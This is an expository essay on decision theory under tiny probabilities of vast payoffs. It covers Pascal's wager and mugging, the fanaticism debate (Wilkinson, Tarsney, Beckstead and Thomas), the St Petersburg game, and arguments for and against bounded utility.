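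Chen and Rubio work through a case with three gods. Zeus gives infinite happiness to his own followers and damns everyone else, Athena rewards everybody, and Apollo rewards atheists and damns the rest. If a person gives Zeus a probability of 0.5, Athena 0.3, Apollo 0.1 and no god 0.1, following Zeus is worth about 0.7ω and atheism about −0.1ω. If she gives Zeus 0.1, Athena 0.2, Apollo 0.2 and no god 0.5, atheism is worth about 0.3ω and following Zeus only 0.1ω. The infinite payoffs are the same in both cases, so whether she should be religious depends on her probabilities.

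This undoes Pascal's most remarkable claim, that we have a reason to believe in God however weak the evidence, as long as God's existence is possible. Chen and Rubio conclude that the mathematics of infinite payoffs is sound but that Pascal's argument still fails. Bartha is less troubled, since people who assign different probabilities can reasonably make different wagers. He notes that atheism still loses unless the chance of an infinite reward for atheists is high enough, and he thinks the main task is to justify the probabilities.

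Another problem with the repaired theory is that if two actions differ by even one in a trillion in their chance of the infinite good, that difference outweighs everything finite at stake between them. Jackson and Rogers accept this, and say that finite consequences matter only when the infinite ones are balanced. But infinite consequences will hardly ever balance exactly. A person deciding whether to take a job or treat an illness would first have to ask how each choice affects her chance of salvation, and nobody can estimate such effects to one part in a trillion.

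She could avoid this by denying that any good is infinitely better than the rest. On Bartha's definition, calling salvation infinitely good means preferring any chance of it to any worldly prize. He admits that the wager therefore does not apply to someone without that preference, and that the preference itself may look fanatical. Ord also acknowledges that his own theory is fanatical in this sense. His best guess is that the solution is to limit what morality can demand, so that taking the infinite gamble might be better but declining it would still be permissible. He doubts that changing how the theory treats infinity would solve the problem, because very large finite payoffs raise much the same one.

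## The view that payoffs are finite but have no upper limit

Pascal's reasoning can still apply when all payoffs are finite. If finite prizes can be arbitrarily large, an agent with unbounded utility might give up any finite amount for a nonzero chance, however small, of a large enough prize.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people by magic if he isn't paid. The philosopher Bostrom (2009), in a paper of the same title, turned the example into a dialogue with smaller numbers.

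In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, the mugger will come back tomorrow with ten times as much. Pascal puts the chance of that at perhaps one in 1,000 and refuses. The mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the wallet's contents, which would be a good bet at the same odds. Pascal refuses again because he thinks the man is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100.

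The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can give Pascal any finite amount of happiness. Pascal values each happy day as much as the last. He puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and would keep any promise he made at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it:

Expected gain: 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days

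Cost: 1 happy day

The deal has an expected surplus of 99 days. Pascal would break even at a probability of one in 10¹⁸, and the probability he has just stated is 100 times higher, so he hands over the wallet.

Shortly before he pays, Pascal admits that he has begun to doubt the mathematics of infinity. The mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite", which avoids most of the objections to the wager. Tossing a coin to decide whether to pay is now worse than paying, because it halves the expected surplus to 49.5 days. Every option has a definite expected value. The continuity axiom also holds, since a one-in-10¹⁸ chance of the prize is exactly as good as one happy day. The argument also doesn't require the prize to be the best thing possible, because the mugger could always have offered more.

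The many-gods objection also loses much of its force. Suppose Pascal worries about a perverse magician who would take 1,000 quadrillion happy days away from anyone who paid. Infinite payoffs would leave him with ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, but he can subtract finite ones. If the perverse magician is 90% as likely as the honest one, paying still has an expected surplus of 9 days. The two possibilities cancel closely enough for Pascal to keep his wallet only if their probabilities are within 1% of each other, or within 0.001% if the stakes are a thousand times larger.

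Some readers of Yudkowsky's post, *Pascal's Mugging*, objected that paying seems as likely to cause the threatened deaths as to prevent them. Another reader answered that people keep their word more often than chance. Even a very slight tendency to do so favors paying if the stakes are high enough.

### Can the probability keep up with the promise?

Pascal's reply about the 20,000 livres suggests a better defense. Larger promises are harder to believe, so perhaps the probability falls as fast as the prize grows. If the chance of receiving N happy days were at most one in N, the expected gain could not exceed one day, and no promise would be worth more than the wallet. Pascal loses because he assigns one probability to every promise the mugger might make, which lets the mugger choose the prize afterward.

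Yudkowsky argued that a standard way of assigning probabilities does not give this protection. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical form of the principle that simpler explanations are likelier, bases a hypothesis's probability on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the probability, but a short program can describe an enormous number.

He illustrated this with a notation in which arrows stand for repeated operations. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with about 7.6 trillion layers. The stranger in his example threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people. If an additional arrow took ten more bits to describe, it would make the threat about a thousand times less probable, but it would increase the number of victims by a far larger factor.

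A different rule could also penalize hypotheses that need a lot of computation. Yudkowsky considered this but was uneasy because it might favor the hypothesis that galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop over the hypothesis that they are real. He worried about an AI that calculated such probabilities instead of dismissing the mugger, since a tiny chance of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths could override everything else in its calculations. He said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay the five dollars, but he had no solution.

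Someone with unbounded utility can refuse to pay a mugger if she has good reason to think that the probability of receiving the promised payoff shrinks at least as fast as the payoff grows. This defends her against muggers who make up numbers, but not against gambles whose probability is already fixed, such as a lottery with a known number of tickets. Most of the philosophical debate concerns gambles of that kind.

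### What fanaticism claims

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines the thesis as follows. For every probability ε greater than zero and every finite value v, there is a finite value V such that

a chance ε of V, and otherwise 0, is better than v for certain.

Since V can depend on ε, fanaticism implies only that some finite prize would be large enough, at the probability Pascal states, to justify handing over his wallet. It doesn't imply that he should hand it over.

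The value scale in the definition has no natural zero, so "otherwise 0" can stand for any outcome worse than the sure one. Tarsney illustrates this with a choice between a gamble and a guaranteed good future for all sentient life on Earth, lasting hundreds of millions of years. The gamble has a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of an even better future and otherwise immediately annihilates all life. If fanaticism is true, some finite future is good enough to make the gamble the right choice.

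Tarsney also defines a negative version, which says that one should accept a guaranteed bad outcome to avoid any chance, however small, of a sufficiently worse one. He expects many people to find this easier to accept than the positive version, even though the formal arguments for the two are the same.

Maximizing expected value leads to fanaticism whenever value has no upper bound, but a person can reject that rule and still be a fanatic. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which allows for caution, an agent transforms a probability before multiplying it by the prize. Suppose she squares it, so that a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion. She will still give up a sure thing for that chance if the prize is worth more than a trillion times as much, while an expected-value maximizer would do so for a prize worth more than a million times as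 much. Beckstead and Thomas observe that this kind of risk aversion avoids fanaticism only if utility is also bounded.

### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas tell a story in which a series of sensible choices leads a man to fanaticism. God visits him on his deathbed and gives him a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for ten years and works with probability 0.999. The man accepts. The devil next offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and continues making offers, each of which multiplies the length of the life by ten and the chance of getting it by 0.999.

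| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | About 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

After 50,000 trades he has a ticket for an unimaginably long life that is almost certain not to work, and he dies that night.

Every trade multiplied his expected number of happy years by 9.99, so if he values each year equally and maximizes expected value, he was right to accept them all. Even without using expected value, it is hard to say where he should have stopped. The 693rd trade, for example, takes his chance of survival just below one half, but it lowers that chance by only a twentieth of a percentage point and makes his life ten times as long if he survives.

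Beckstead and Thomas generalize the story by proving that every theory of how to rank uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Recklessness is their name for what Wilkinson calls fanaticism. A theory is timid if it refuses a trade like the devil's at some point, however small the drop in probability. More exactly, no matter how strictly we define a slight decrease, there is a payoff x and a slight decrease in probability from p to q such that the theory ranks x with probability p as no worse than any finite payoff, however large, with probability q. A theory is non-transitive if it ranks A above B and B above C but does not rank A above C.

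There is no fourth possibility. If a theory isn't timid, there is always a trade that slightly lowers the probability of a payoff and is still an improvement. Starting from any sure payoff, a finite number of such trades can bring the probability down to any positive level. If the theory is also transitive, the final prospect is better than the sure payoff, which is recklessness. The argument doesn't depend on the devil's numbers. If a drop of 0.1% seems too large, he can offer drops of 0.0001% and reach the same point after about 50 million trades.

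Giving up transitivity is an unattractive solution. If the man prefers each ticket to the one before but also prefers the first to the last, the devil could charge him a little for every trade and then a little more to return his original ticket. The man would then have the same ticket he started with and less money.

Timidity is the more popular escape, but Beckstead and Thomas argue that it is harder to accept than it looks, even if refusing one of 50,000 trades may seem a minor drawback. On one timid theory, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a rescue of 1,000 people. Someone redesigns the rescue to save 10,000 people, but one time in a hundred it goes wrong and saves only 999, which is surely still an improvement. A further redesign saves 100,000 people when the rescue works and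 998 when it goes wrong.

After 1,000 such changes, a rescue that goes wrong saves nobody, and one that works saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people. The raffle now has a 9.9% chance of saving that many, but under the timid theory it is not better than the original raffle. The theory therefore implies that at least one of the changes was not an improvement. Yet each change gave up only one life in an outcome with a 0.1% probability, and it multiplied by ten the number of lives saved in an outcome that was 99 times as likely.

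Someone whose utility has an upper limit can explain her refusal. Once the rescue saves enough people, saving ten times as many adds almost nothing to her utility, while losing a life from a much smaller rescue still matters. Her explanation needs a good reason why extra lives should eventually add almost nothing, so this argument shows a drawback of timidity but doesn't prove that nobody should accept it.

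### Dyson's Wager

Wilkinson's defense of fanaticism starts with a choice between two charities, which he calls Dyson's Wager after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor has $2,000. If she gives it to a charity that distributes bed nets, it will certainly prevent one death from malaria. She could instead fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that should be common in the distant future. Her donation would then have a tiny chance, for example one in 10¹⁰⁰, of making the research succeed and so bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence.

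The case for the research does not need any arithmetic with infinity, even though the prize is infinite. If fanaticism is true, a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of some finite number of blissful lives is better than saving one life for certain. Infinitely many such lives are better than that finite number, so the same chance of infinitely many is at least as good as the chance of finitely many. By transitivity, the research is better than saving the one life.

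Beckstead and Thomas use the same reasoning to show that anyone who is reckless about finite payoffs must prefer any positive chance of an infinite payoff to any sure finite one, provided she thinks the infinite payoff is better than every finite one. If she also admits that an infinite payoff is possible, she can't set Pascal's wager aside as a separate puzzle about infinity.

Most people find the verdict in Dyson's Wager absurd. Wilkinson replies that people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study he cites, mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. If people treat a 1% chance as zero, their reaction to a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰ is weak evidence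 that the verdict is wrong.

This is a fair point, but it also weakens his own side. The devil's trades look attractive because a drop of 0.1% seems too small to matter, which is also an intuition about a small probability. The evidence is a reason for both sides to look for arguments that rely less on such intuitions.

The philosopher Bradley Monton raises a different objection, which is that we only live once. The usual case for maximizing expected value is that it works out well in the long run, but nobody lives long enough to repeat a one-in-a-trillion gamble until it succeeds. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force when a person is choosing for herself. But he answers that in moral decisions, many people are making choices that affect how the world goes, and if they all maximize expected value, some of their long shots will succeed.

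Whether a large number of gambles makes at least one success likely depends on the odds of each gamble. If ten billion people each took a million independent gambles with a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of success, the probability of even one success would be about one in 10⁸⁴. Wilkinson notes that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, which would be enough to make a success likely, but then the case for taking such a gamble on Earth depends on the outcomes of gambles taken elsewhere in the universe.

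### The argument from scale

Wilkinson concedes that a critic could reject one of the trades, so he offers an argument that doesn't assume each trade is an improvement.

Suppose a critic of fanaticism would rather save 100 lives for certain than take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Suppose also that she would give up a smaller sure benefit for such a chance, such as saving one life for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion. If we multiply the payoffs in this second choice by 100, she must choose between saving 100 lives for certain and a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 100 trillion, and she refuses the gamble. Her preference has reversed even though the probabilities are the same and all the payoffs have grown in proportion, which violates a principle Wilkinson calls Scale Independence.

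If there is no such benefit, she avoids that problem but faces a worse one. She would not take a one-in-a-billion chance of any prize over even the slightest certain good, such as curing one headache. In any list of probabilities running from certainty down to one in a billion, however closely spaced, there must then be two neighbors such that no prize at the lower probability is better than any benefit at the higher one. Otherwise, a chain of improvements would lead from a sure headache cure to a one-in-a-billion chance of something better. So at some point, an imperceptible drop in probability matters at least as much as the difference between curing a headache and saving a trillion lives.

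The second half of this argument is convincing, since a sharp boundary of that kind is hard to believe in. The first half is a stronger claim than it seems. Wilkinson defends Scale Independence by arguing that an extra life is worth the same however many others there are. But a person can agree with that and still become more cautious as the stakes rise. She might choose an even chance of saving three people over saving one for certain, and then save a billion people for certain rather than take an even chance of saving three billion. She can value each life equally in both cases and have an attitude to risk that depends on how much is at stake, which expected utility theory allows.

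Wilkinson relies most on another argument, that people who reject fanaticism must let remote events they cannot affect, such as those in ancient Egypt, influence their choices. This argument applies most directly to theories that put a limit on utility.

### The argument from each person's interests

Tarsney thinks the best argument for fanaticism starts from the interests of each individual, though he ultimately rejects the argument. It does not assume that people should maximize expected value or accept trades like the devil's. It has four premises.

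The first, Positive Additions, is that if one outcome is worse than another, we can always make it the better of the two by adding enough people with good enough lives. The second, Superdominance, is that if every possible outcome of one prospect is better than every possible outcome of another, we should prefer the first prospect. The third is transitivity. The fourth, Anteriority, is that if two prospects give every possible person the same chances of the same kinds of life, including the same chance of never existing, neither is better than the other.

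A simple case with a one-in-1,000 chance shows how these premises lead to fanaticism. Let the sure option be a flourishing world and the alternative a bleak one, and suppose that adding a million happy people to the bleak world would make it better than the flourishing one. Imagine a wheel with 1,000 equally likely numbers and 1,000 separate groups of a million possible people. We can use the wheel to decide who is added to the bleak world in two ways:

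| | Wheel stops at 1 | Wheel stops at 2 | … | Wheel stops at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out prospect | Group 1 is added | Group 2 is added | … | Group 1,000 is added |
| Concentrated prospect | All 1,000 groups are added | Nobody is added | … | Nobody is added |

Under the spread-out prospect, a million happy people are certain to exist in addition to the population of the bleak world. The result is better than the flourishing world whatever number comes up, so by Superdominance we should prefer the spread-out prospect to the flourishing world.

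The concentrated prospect gives a one-in-1,000 chance of a billion extra happy people, and otherwise the world is bleak. But each possible person has a one-in-1,000 chance of a happy life under either prospect, so by Anteriority the two are equally good. By transitivity, we should prefer the concentrated prospect to the certainty of the flourishing world. A wheel with a trillion numbers would give the same result for a one-in-a-trillion chance. Tarsney's full proof adds one more state, in which all the groups exist, to show that the same prize is also large enough at every higher probability.

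Theories on which additional people matter less and less can still accept Positive Additions, because it doesn't require each new life to add as much value as the last. People who think some suffering is too terrible for any amount of happiness to outweigh would reject it, and so would those who think populations of different sizes can't be compared. Superdominance and transitivity are harder to reject than Positive Additions.

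Tarsney derives the remaining principle, Anteriority, from two simpler ideas. One is that a person's prospects are equally good for her if they give her the same chances of the same lives. The other is that if two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. Both sound like ordinary concern for individuals, but together they rule out any preference about how different people's fortunes are combined. An agent with bounded utility has such a preference. She would choose the spread-out prospect because a guaranteed million extra lives adds more to her expected utility than a one-in-1,000 chance of a billion. According to this argument, she has no reason for that preference from the point of view of the people concerned.

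### How the premises come apart

The argument above used only gambles with finitely many outcomes. Tarsney proves that if we allow infinitely many, Anteriority and Superdominance contradict each other, given Positive Additions and a matching premise that we can always make an outcome worse by adding enough people with bad lives.

His construction becomes easy to check if we give it simple numbers. Count a good life as +1 and a bad life as −1, and add people to some existing population according to the toss of a fair coin. State 1 occurs if the first tails comes on the first toss, state 2 if it comes on the second, and so on, so the states have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The groups of added people double in size. In the first of two prospects, which we can call Up, they fare as follows:

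| Group | State 1 (1/2) | State 2 (1/4) | State 3 (1/8) | State 4 (1/16) | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | … |
| 2 people | Not born | Good | Bad | Bad | … |
| 4 people | Not born | Not born | Good | Bad | … |
| 8 people | Not born | Not born | Not born | Good | … |
| Total change in value | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | … |

In state 3, four people have good lives and three have bad ones, so the total is +1. The total is also +1 in every other state, because each new group has one more member than all the earlier groups together.

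The other prospect, Down, has the same table with good and bad lives swapped, so its total is −1 in every state. Up is sure to make the world better and Down is sure to make it worse, so by Superdominance we should prefer Up.

Up and Down give each person the same chances of a good life and of a bad one, because the probability of any state equals the combined probability of all the states after it. In Up, the person in the first group has a one-half chance of a good life, from state 1, and a one-half chance of a bad life, from all the later states combined. In Down, she also has a one-half chance of each. Each member of the second group has a one-quarter chance of each in both prospects. By Anteriority, Up and Down are therefore equally good.

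The contradiction arises only if there is no last state. If there were one, the final group would have good lives in Up and bad lives in Down, with no later state to offset this difference, so Anteriority would no longer apply. Tarsney notes that Russell and Kowalczyk have found the same kind of inconsistency in related arguments for fanaticism.

### What defenders of fanaticism can answer

The simplest answer is to restrict the premises to gambles with finitely many outcomes, since the argument for fanaticism compares only those. Tarsney's proof does not show that Anteriority and Superdominance conflict for such gambles. Many principles hold for finite collections but fail for infinite ones, so a defender can say that Anteriority or Superdominance does too. She can give a similar answer to the complaint that fanatics must value some gambles, like the St Petersburg game, above every prize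 those gambles could yield.

Tarsney grants that this restriction would rescue the argument, but he doubts that anyone who adopts it still has a good reason to believe the restricted principle. If we should accept Anteriority because only the prospects of individuals matter, that reason applies equally when there are infinitely many outcomes. Once we admit that Anteriority fails in those cases, we need some other reason to trust it in finite ones.

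He prefers to give up Anteriority. Applying it requires identifying the same person across possible worlds, including people who might never exist, and he doubts that such identifications are real enough to matter morally. He admits that this reason is somewhat idiosyncratic and does not expect it to convince everyone.

His other reason is an example in which a black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years and humanity can build only one of two starships. Design 1 will work only if a certain theory of physics is true, and Design 2 only if a rival theory is. The theories are equally likely. If the first is true, the universe is vast and almost certainly contains millions of other civilizations, whereas if the second is true, we are probably alone. Both designs give each person the same chances, so Anteriority implies that we should be indifferent between them.

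Tarsney thinks it would be reasonable to choose Design 2, which makes it very likely that intelligent life will flourish somewhere, either because the universe is full of it or because we survive. Design 1 carries a 50% risk of a universe with nobody left in it. If it is rational to care about avoiding that outcome, then it is rational to care about how different people's fortunes are combined, and the argument from individual interests fails.

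The example is persuasive, but a fanatic can dispute it. Neither starship affects the other civilizations, and we will almost certainly never meet them. Our descendants would be just as well off whether or not those civilizations exist. The fanatic can say that strangers in distant galaxies should not determine which ship we build, and that preferring Design 2 lets them do so. Who is right depends on whether a universe that isn't empty has value beyond that of the lives in it. Someone who thinks it does could also count that value as part of the outcomes, and then choosing Design 2 would be no objection to maximizing expected value.

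A defender can also criticize the opposing view. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney shows that people who reject fanaticism in its most general form end up with circular preferences. Suppose someone holds that giving one more person twenty extra years of happy life, whatever else happens, is always better than changing the probability of any outcome by one in a million. Her view seems sensible.

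Imagine a lottery with a million equally likely tickets, each of which gives twenty extra years to 1,000,001 people. We offer a decision-maker a change that adds one beneficiary to every ticket but removes 1,000,001 from ticket number 1. She accepts because the gain is certain and the loss has only a one-in-a-million probability. We then offer her the same change for ticket number 2, and so on through all the tickets. By the end, every ticket has gained 1,000,000 beneficiaries and lost 1,000,001. She accepted each change as an improvement, but together they guarantee that one fewer person will get the extra years.

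To avoid this she has to deny that her preferences should be free of cycles, that a certain better outcome is preferable to a certain worse one, or that any outcome could be improved. Each is hard to give up. But the argument works only against someone who never lets small changes in probability outweigh a sure improvement. It does not affect someone who merely prefers some certain good to every long shot, as an agent with bounded utility does. Tarsney finds that turning it into a positive argument for even a weak form of fanaticism takes considerably more contentious premises.

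## The view that utility has an upper limit

An agent whose utility has an upper limit can refuse any gamble, however good the prize, if the odds are poor enough. The usual argument for such a limit comes from an eighteenth-century coin game in which every prize is finite but the expected value is infinite.

### The St Petersburg game

A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. She wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each prize is twice as large as the one before and half as likely, so they all add the same amount to the expected value:

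(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

A player who maximizes expected money should therefore give everything she owns for one game, even though she has a three-in-four chance of winning $4 or less. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the game in 1713, thought nobody sensible would pay even 20 coins for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes that the result looks like a counterexample to maximizing expected value, though it is not strictly a paradox because no contradiction follows.

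One reply is that no casino could pay the larger prizes. Each toss a casino can cover adds $1 to the value of the game, so a casino with $1.1 billion, which can cover 30 tosses, offers a game worth about $30. This is a good reason not to pay much at a real casino, but it is less help to someone who thinks that utility has no limit, because the prizes don't have to be money. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, suggests days of life instead.

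Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published a more influential answer in 1738. He argued that an extra dollar matters less to a person the more she already has, and that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth. Gabriel Cramer had suggested a square root ten years earlier. If we use logarithms to base 2 and ignore the player's existing wealth, $2 has a utility of 1, $4 a utility of 2 and $8 a utility of 3. The game's expected utility is then 2, the same as the utility of a sure $4. With Cramer's square root, the game is worth about $5.83. If we include existing wealth, as Bernoulli did, a person with $1,000 should pay up to about $11 and a millionaire up to about $21.

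These are sensible prices, but they depend on how fast the prizes grow. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that a game with faster-growing prizes brings the problem back. Suppose the prizes are $4, $16, $256 and so on, each the square of the last:

| First heads on toss | Chance | Original prize | Adds to expected log utility | Faster prize | Adds to expected log utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
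| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | 0.5 | $4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | 0.5 | $16 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | 0.375 | $256 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $16 | 0.25 | $65,536 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | $32 | 0.156 | $4.3 billion | 1 |
| All tosses | 1 | | 2 | | ∞ |

The same trick produces a game with infinite expected utility for any utility function without an upper limit. For each toss n, we can choose a prize with a utility of at least 2ⁿ, so every toss adds at least 1 to the expected utility. If no prize has a utility above some limit B, the trick fails because no gamble can have an expected utility above B.

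Muller and Marwala (2019), in *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox*, list Kenneth Arrow and Robert Aumann among the economists who followed Menger in requiring a limit, either on utility or on the number of tosses. They also link Aumann to the idea that a human lifespan sets a natural limit, since even an infinite reward has only finite value to someone with a few decades to enjoy it. This reasoning makes sense for a gambler spending her winnings but is less convincing if the prizes are other people's lives.

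### The case from the axioms

By the time of Aumann's *The St. Petersburg paradox* (1977), the argument for an upper limit rested on the axioms that economists use to justify maximizing expected utility, and no longer on what people would pay for a coin game. Those axioms imply a limit by themselves if they apply to gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

Kosonen derives the limit from continuity. If utility is unbounded, some St Petersburg game has infinite expected utility, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of playing it beats any sure finite prize. Continuity rules this out, so to keep continuity we have to exclude either the game or unbounded utility.

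Leonard Savage's axioms, which derive both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences, also imply that utility is bounded. *Utility need not be bounded*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this may be an accident of how Savage set up his system. It proposes revised axioms that permit both bounded and unbounded utility. Under these axioms, some infinite games have no value, just as some functions have no integral. If both sets of axioms are available, someone who prefers Savage's because they imply a limit is arguing in a circle and needs another reason to believe in the limit.

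Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, gives a reason for an upper limit that does not rely on Savage's system. His proof does not assume that a utility function exists, or even that preferences are transitive. He starts with an endless list of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last, meaning that anyone would exchange a prize for an even chance of the next one. He adds a dominance principle, under which a lottery improves if we replace every possible result with something better.

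Suppose a lottery pays nothing with a chance of 1/2, prize 1 with a chance of 1/4, prize 2 with a chance of 1/8, and so on. Then suppose we replace each result with an even chance of nothing or the next prize up. Every replacement is an improvement. For example, a player who would have got nothing now has an even chance of prize 1, and a player who would have got prize 1 now has an even chance of prize 2.

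| Result | Chance before | Source of the new chance | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | Half of every old chance: 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … | 1/2 |
| Prize 1 | 1/4 | Half the old chance of nothing | 1/4 |
| Prize 2 | 1/8 | Half the old chance of prize 1 | 1/8 |
| Prize 3 | 1/16 | Half the old chance of prize 2 | 1/16 |

The chances have not changed. By the dominance principle, the lottery is better than itself, which is impossible.

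Christiano later proved a similar result from weaker assumptions. The idea is that a player who has just seen her winnings from a St Petersburg game would always swap them for a 50% chance of playing again, since any finite sum is worth less than that chance. Since she would swap whatever she had won, she should also be willing to swap before looking. That would make a 50% chance of playing at least as good as playing for certain, when it should be worse.

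Kosonen describes how someone could exploit a person whose utility has no upper limit. The person holds a ticket for a St Petersburg game with a small bonus added to each prize. She knows that once she sees her prize, she will pay $100 to exchange it for a new game without the bonus. To avoid that, she pays $50 now to keep her ticket and receive no more offers, though she could have kept it for free by refusing every offer. A person with bounded utility does not have this problem, because the game has a finite value to her and she will keep a large enough prize.

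Several readers of Christiano's post replied that the infinite lottery causes the contradiction. The contradiction disappears if preferences cover only gambles with finitely many outcomes, or if very good outcomes are always so improbable that expected utility stays finite. Christiano answered that his own beliefs about the world already resemble a St Petersburg game, at least with respect to the expected number of happy people. We can't put a definite limit on how many people the universe might contain, and larger numbers don't seem to become improbable fast enough to keep the expectation finite.

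If Christiano is right, anyone who cares about the total number of happy people faces these gambles in ordinary life, and excluding them by definition does not solve the problem. But he also admits that unbounded utility is a claim about what people want, and it is not clear that a proof can give them a reason to want something else. The axiomatic case shows that accepting unbounded utility requires giving up either some attractive principle or the aim of ranking every gamble. It does not settle whether accepting a limit would mean giving up less.

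### A limit of one million

To see what a limit does, suppose a rescue service gives the saving of v lives a utility of

v / (v + K), where K is one million.

Utility rises with every life saved but never reaches 1. K is the number of lives saved at which utility reaches 0.5. The service can save 1,000 people for certain, which has a utility of 1,000 / 1,001,000, or about 0.001. The table shows how likely a larger rescue must be to have the same expected utility.

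| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Utility | Break-even probability with the limit | Break-even probability with linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0099 | 10.1% | 10% |
| 1 million | 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 0.999 | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 1 trillion | 0.999999 | 0.0999% | 1 in a billion |
| Any number | Less than 1 | More than 0.0999% | No lower limit |

The limit makes little difference for ordinary rescues. But it implies that saving 1,000 lives for certain is better than any gamble with less than about a 0.1% chance of success, however many lives the gamble could save. With linear utility, any chance above one in a billion of saving a trillion lives would be better than saving the 1,000.

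The service still takes small probabilities into account. If it could save only one person for certain, it would prefer a one-in-100,000 chance of saving a trillion, because a single life has a utility of only about one in a million. If it could save 1,000 people for certain, it would refuse the same gamble. Wilkinson objects to this change of preference with scale, which every bounded utility function produces for some choices.

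Kosonen argues that an agent with bounded utility will still pay Pascal's mugger something, since a tiny chance of getting close to the limit is worth a little. The agent won't hand over everything at once, but might lose it all if the mugger keeps coming back.

### Near-indifference between enormous goods

A utility function with an upper limit has to flatten, and once it does, even vast differences between outcomes barely change utility. With K at one million, the rescue service would rather save 100 million people for certain than take a 99% chance of saving all eight billion. The certain rescue has a utility of 0.9901, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.9899. Few people would let almost everyone on Earth die to avoid a 1% risk of saving nobody.

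The flattening also affects gambles with no small probabilities at all. Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone for whom ten billion extra years of happy life come close to the limit. She can choose between two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Option B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

She may choose A, because one more second of misery can reduce her utility by more than the extra years add. In the rescue example, suppose one plan saves a trillion people on heads and one person on tails, and another saves ten trillion on heads and nobody on tails. The service prefers the first plan, giving up an even chance of saving nine trillion more people for an even chance of saving one person.

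If utility also has a lower limit, the same problem arises with suffering. Kosonen compares two coin tosses that both create a huge number of miserable lives on heads. The second creates far more of them, but on tails it gives lollipops to two people instead of one. If both heads outcomes are already close to the lower limit, the extra lollipop can make the second toss better on this view. Kosonen calls these consequences "ethically untenable", and it is hard to imagine anyone defending the lollipop case. Someone could accept an upper limit and reject a lower one, but they would then accept any finite harm to avoid a tiny chance of something sufficiently terrible.

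### Ancient Egypt and the distant galaxies

The slope of a bounded utility function depends on how much good there already is, so which option is better can depend on things that neither option affects. Wilkinson calls this the Egyptology Objection. Philosophers first used it against the view that we should maximize average well-being, which implies that whether to have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson argues that a bounded utility function has the same defect if it applies to all the value in the world, past and present.

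The rescue service shows how large the effect can be. Suppose it applies its utility function to all the good lives there have ever been, including a number b that its decision can't change. It then chooses exactly as if K were replaced by K + b. Now offer it a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and a 0.15% chance of saving a million. If b is zero, the break-even probability is 0.2%, so the service chooses the sure rescue. If historians discover that a lost civilization contained 100 million good lives, the break-even probability falls to 0.101% and the service should gamble, even though nothing about the rescue has changed.

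The discovery also weakens the protection the limit was supposed to give. If b is zero, a sure 1,000 lives beats every gamble with a chance below one in 1,000. If there have been 100 million good lives in the past, it is guaranteed to beat a gamble only when the gamble's chance is below about one in 100,000. With 100 billion past lives, that threshold falls to about one in 100 million.

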